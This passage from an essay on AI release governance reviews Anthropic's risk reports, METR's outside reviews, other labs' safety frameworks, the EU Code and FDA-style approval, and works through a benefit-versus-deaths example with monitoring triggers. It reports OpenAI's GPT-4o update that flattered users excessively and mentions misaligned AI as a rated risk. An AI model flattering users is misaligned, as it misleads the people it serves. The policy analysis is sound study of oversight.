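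The second report, Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) of August, raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned AI, systems that act against their developers' intentions, from very low to low. According to thezvi, the company also put the chance of a catastrophe from a new biological weapon at up to 1 in 50 per decade, and cited estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. That range is very wide, but readers can at least dispute it. The benefits that thezvi lists are mostly things the company did, such as delaying the wide release of Mythos Preview, supporting safety laws and publishing information about its models. Anthropic again concluded that it passes the test. Thezvi finds some merit in its case but comments that the company "cannot be objective about this".

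Anthropic's separate Public Benefit Report (2026) comes closer to addressing who gains. It states the company's goal that everyone should share AI's benefits, and gives examples from poorer countries. Staff at the World Health Organization's Africa office now produce a report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, a team used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards, which showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The team is investigating, and the women will benefit if it finds a way to close the gap. These examples are more informative than a count of users, but the company chose them, and a list of successes cannot show how benefits compare with harms for any group.

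### Who checks the company's reasoning

Outside reviewers, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have found weaknesses in Anthropic's account of the risks. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its February claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI automating research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

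Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to assess the evidence on risk, the quality of the reasoning and the company's redactions, and to recommend ways of reducing risk. A reviewer may dispute a claim about benefits, but the policy doesn't require anyone to verify one.

The reviewers also work under limits. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, although the company redacted nothing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review but had not done so for the August report. An outside review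 is compulsory only if a report is heavily redacted and covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic said in November that it had met that threshold, so its next heavily redacted report should need one.

A developer that assesses the benefits of its own models has a conflict of interest, and a lot of money is now at stake. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share offering of 19 November 2026 raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Hiscott and Hendrycks write for the Center for AI Safety, which organised a public statement criticising the company. In Anthropic's own survey, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

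A developer with a conflict of interest can still report accurate figures, and Anthropic has published facts that embarrass it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in its August report that the filters had been off for these chats for eleven months. Drug companies have the same conflict when they test their own products, so the FDA obtains the trial data, repeats the important analyses and inspects trial sites. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer propose an estimate of the benefits, as long as someone with no stake in the release could recalculate it from the original data.

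### Other companies' limits and the EU Code

OpenAI's framework is closer to a cap. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Once a model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas, OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. An internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it has to say so publicly.

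OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The invented model would need at least 20 years to kill 2,000 people, and they would die one at a time, so the cap probably wouldn't stop it. OpenAI tests how its models respond to suicidal users, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard tests. But it did not announce a score that would block a release.

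Google DeepMind also sets capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Before general release, an internal governance body must accept a written argument that those safeguards are adequate. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to its list of risks, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Manipulation is closer to what families allege in the chatbot lawsuits, but Google DeepMind's threshold also concerns harm on a severe scale.

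Meta's February 2025 framework combines the two rules. The company promises not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out certain catastrophic attacks unless it can reduce the risk, and to stop developing one that would uniquely enable such an attack. But it also says it considers both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and release its models.

California's SB 53 draws a similar line. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A hundred people dying at home in separate incidents would not meet that definition, although another California law, on companion chatbots, addresses some of the same harm.

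The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, requires companies that sign it to define levels of each serious risk, add a safety margin, and proceed only if they judge both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. The rule for accepting risk covers risks, margins and safeguards, and does not include benefits as a reason to accept a higher risk. But each company proposes its own criteria, so one that expected large benefits could still choose a looser limit and try to justify it on other grounds.

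The Code comes closest to covering individual deaths in its rules on incident reporting. If a company learns that its model may have led to a person's death, it must report this to the authorities within 10 days, or within 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. These reports could give a regulator its first systematic record of such cases, but the Code does not set a number of deaths at which a company must restrict or withdraw a model.

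Anthropic itself has proposed stronger legal duties. In June, it published a framework for US legislation that would require outside evaluators and a risk report at least every six months (Anthropic, 2026). The required tests would cover only four categories of risk, so this proposal would also do little for vulnerable users unless legislators added the risks those users face.

### Proposals for approval before release

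Some researchers want a public body to make the decision instead, as the FDA does for drugs. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed that developers of the most capable models be required to pass approval gates during development and before release. The developer would have to prove that the model was safe enough, give the regulator access to it, and pay fees towards the cost. The regulator would keep monitoring the model after release.

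The AI Now Institute, an American research group, consulted people who know the FDA well for *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) and found that the agency's power comes mainly from being able to keep products off the market. Companies run expensive trials because they cannot sell a drug without them, and the trials give the public information that nobody would otherwise have paid to collect. For AI, the equivalent information might come from the missing studies of people in crisis. The institute also stressed that the FDA assesses whether a drug works, an assessment that is often missing from AI regulation.

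Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they define approval regulation as required experiments plus a government licence that depends on the results, and they find several ways it fits advanced AI badly. A regulator would struggle to define the product and might have no basis for putting probabilities on some of the harms. Those harms can also spread beyond the user, and several companies may share responsibility for a single system. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation, but they think governments first need better tests and more experience with other kinds of AI regulation.

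The hardest of these problems is that a general-purpose model has no defined use, so a regulator that approved it "for anything" would have no particular benefit to verify. The regulator could instead approve products built on the model for stated groups, such as a version for 13- to 17-year-olds, and assess what that group gains and loses. This would not cover everything the model can do, but it would cover the group about which a general approval is least informative.

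Frequent updates are easier to handle. Since 2022, US law has let medical device makers submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it runs the agreed tests. An AI company could likewise make small updates freely if the model still met fixed standards in long conversations about suicide. A new feature such as lasting memory or a romantic voice would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

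Delaying the release of a beneficial model also does harm. Suppose the invented model either causes 100 deaths a year with a net gain of 5,000 healthy life-years annually, or causes 300 deaths a year with a net loss of 5,000. A six-month review that always gave the right answer would lose 2,500 healthy life-years in the first case. In the second, it would save 10,000 if the regulator would otherwise have taken two years to discover the problem and withdraw the model. The review is worthwhile if the chance of the second case is above 20%. If monitoring would have led the regulator to withdraw the model after six months, the chance would have to be above 50%.

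This calculation overstates the value of the review, because deaths are so rare that no six-month trial could distinguish 100 a year from 300. A review before release can check how a model behaves and whether its safeguards work, but the regulator has to rely on a limited release and good monitoring to estimate the number of deaths.

The FDA already has to address part of this for medical products. In November 2025 it asked its advisers about mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which it had authorised by then. Its 2026 discussion paper on generative-AI medical devices sets out a risk scheme with two axes. But the agency's authority over devices depends on a product's intended use. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression needs to deal with the FDA, but one whose general-purpose chatbot has far more depressed users may not need to if it makes no medical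 claim.

### The written record

Whoever makes the decision should leave a record that lets an outsider reconstruct it. Nobody could reconstruct the decision to withdraw the psoriasis drug efalizumab. The table shows a record for the invented model, assuming the regulator releases the model with the filter.

| Entry | Record for the invented model |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release with the filter for one year, then decide again |
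| Options rejected | No release; unrestricted release; release to vetted researchers only |
| Groups | 88.2 million unrestricted users at no added risk; 9.8 million users restricted by mistake; 1.6 million vulnerable users restricted; 400,000 vulnerable users missed |
| Evidence | 10,000 healthy life-years gained from research; 20 deaths a year remaining; losses from the restriction unknown |
| Weights | A healthy year lost through death counts 2.5 times as much as one gained in small amounts, as the first panel chose |
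| What would change the decision | More than 80 deaths a year, or restrictions that cost more than about 5.8 hours of healthy life per restricted person each year |
| Objections | The people whom the filter misses risk death for other people's small gains |
| Monitoring | Deaths, suicide attempts and missed crises, reported separately for each group |
| Interests | Who supplied each figure, and what they would gain from release |

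Under the first panel's weights, the 20 remaining deaths count as 2,500 healthy life-years. Subtracting this from the research gain leaves 7,500 healthy life-years, or about 5.8 hours for each of the 11.4 million restricted people. The earlier limit of 3 hours came from comparing the filter with unrestricted release, which this panel would refuse anyway.

The regulator should settle how much weight to give each benefit and harm before it sees the final results, and publish the reasons of anyone who disagreed with the decision. The record of the vote on Opana ER is more useful to later readers than the result alone, because the minority explained what patients would lose.

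For a real model, many of the entries would be ranges, and some would be "unknown". The record should then state which unknown matters most, what study would resolve it, and when the company must deliver the results. The FDA's experience with early approvals shows why the date matters. The agency sometimes approves a drug for a serious disease on preliminary evidence, on condition that the company confirms the benefit later. Many companies were slow to do so, and in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require the confirming trial to be under way before approval. An AI regulator could likewise require the study of vulnerable users to start before release, and restrict the model automatically if the results are late.

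### Monitoring, restriction and withdrawal

A trigger is a result that the regulator has agreed in advance to act on. The regulator expects the invented model, with the filter, to cause about five deaths a quarter, and the first panel's limit of 80 a year is 20 a quarter. The regulator could agree to restrict the model further whenever it counts 11 or more deaths in a quarter. If the true rate is still five, chance alone will set off this trigger in only about one quarter in every 70. If the rate has risen to 20, the count will reach 11 in 99% of quarters.

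This works only if someone can tell which deaths the model caused. Suppose 500 of the vulnerable users would die in a typical quarter anyway. If the deaths caused by the model rose fourfold, from 5 to 20, the total would rise from 505 to 520. But the total varies by about 22 from one quarter to the next by chance, so the regulator could not detect the increase.

The regulator therefore needs triggers based on things that happen more often than deaths. It could set a maximum share of dangerous replies in long conversations about suicide, or a maximum time before a parent receives an alert. It could also use suicide attempts, as measured in randomised trials of safeguards. People outside the company should review the conversations after each reported death, because a single case can reveal a fault that doesn't show up in the averages.

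A company should track results for each group separately, because a total can hide growing harm to one group. Suppose a chatbot causes 80 deaths a year among adults and 20 among teenagers, and an update changes these figures to 50 and 40. The total falls from 100 to 90, so a company that monitors only the total will report an improvement although teenage deaths have doubled. Ordinary user surveys will not reveal this either, because they include so few vulnerable users. The company has to deliberately recruit many more of them.

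The response should depend on where the harm comes from and whom it affects. The regulator can suspend a single feature if that feature causes the harm, and the company can restrict access for one group if the harm falls on that group, while it investigates. Full withdrawal makes sense when neither would work, or when the company will not provide the data needed to find out. The record should also state what evidence would justify lifting a restriction, because a temporary measure that nobody has to review can last for years.

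A company can withdraw a hosted model much faster than a drug. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively, and began removing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it went ahead because automated tests and a trial with users looked good. A written rule that the company must investigate testers' concerns before release, whatever users in the trial prefer, might have helped.

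Withdrawing a model quickly can also hurt people who depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. For a person in crisis, suddenly losing the only thing they confide in could be dangerous. Before release, a company should therefore plan how it would withdraw the model, including which safer version would replace it, how it would warn users, and who would help those who took the loss badly.
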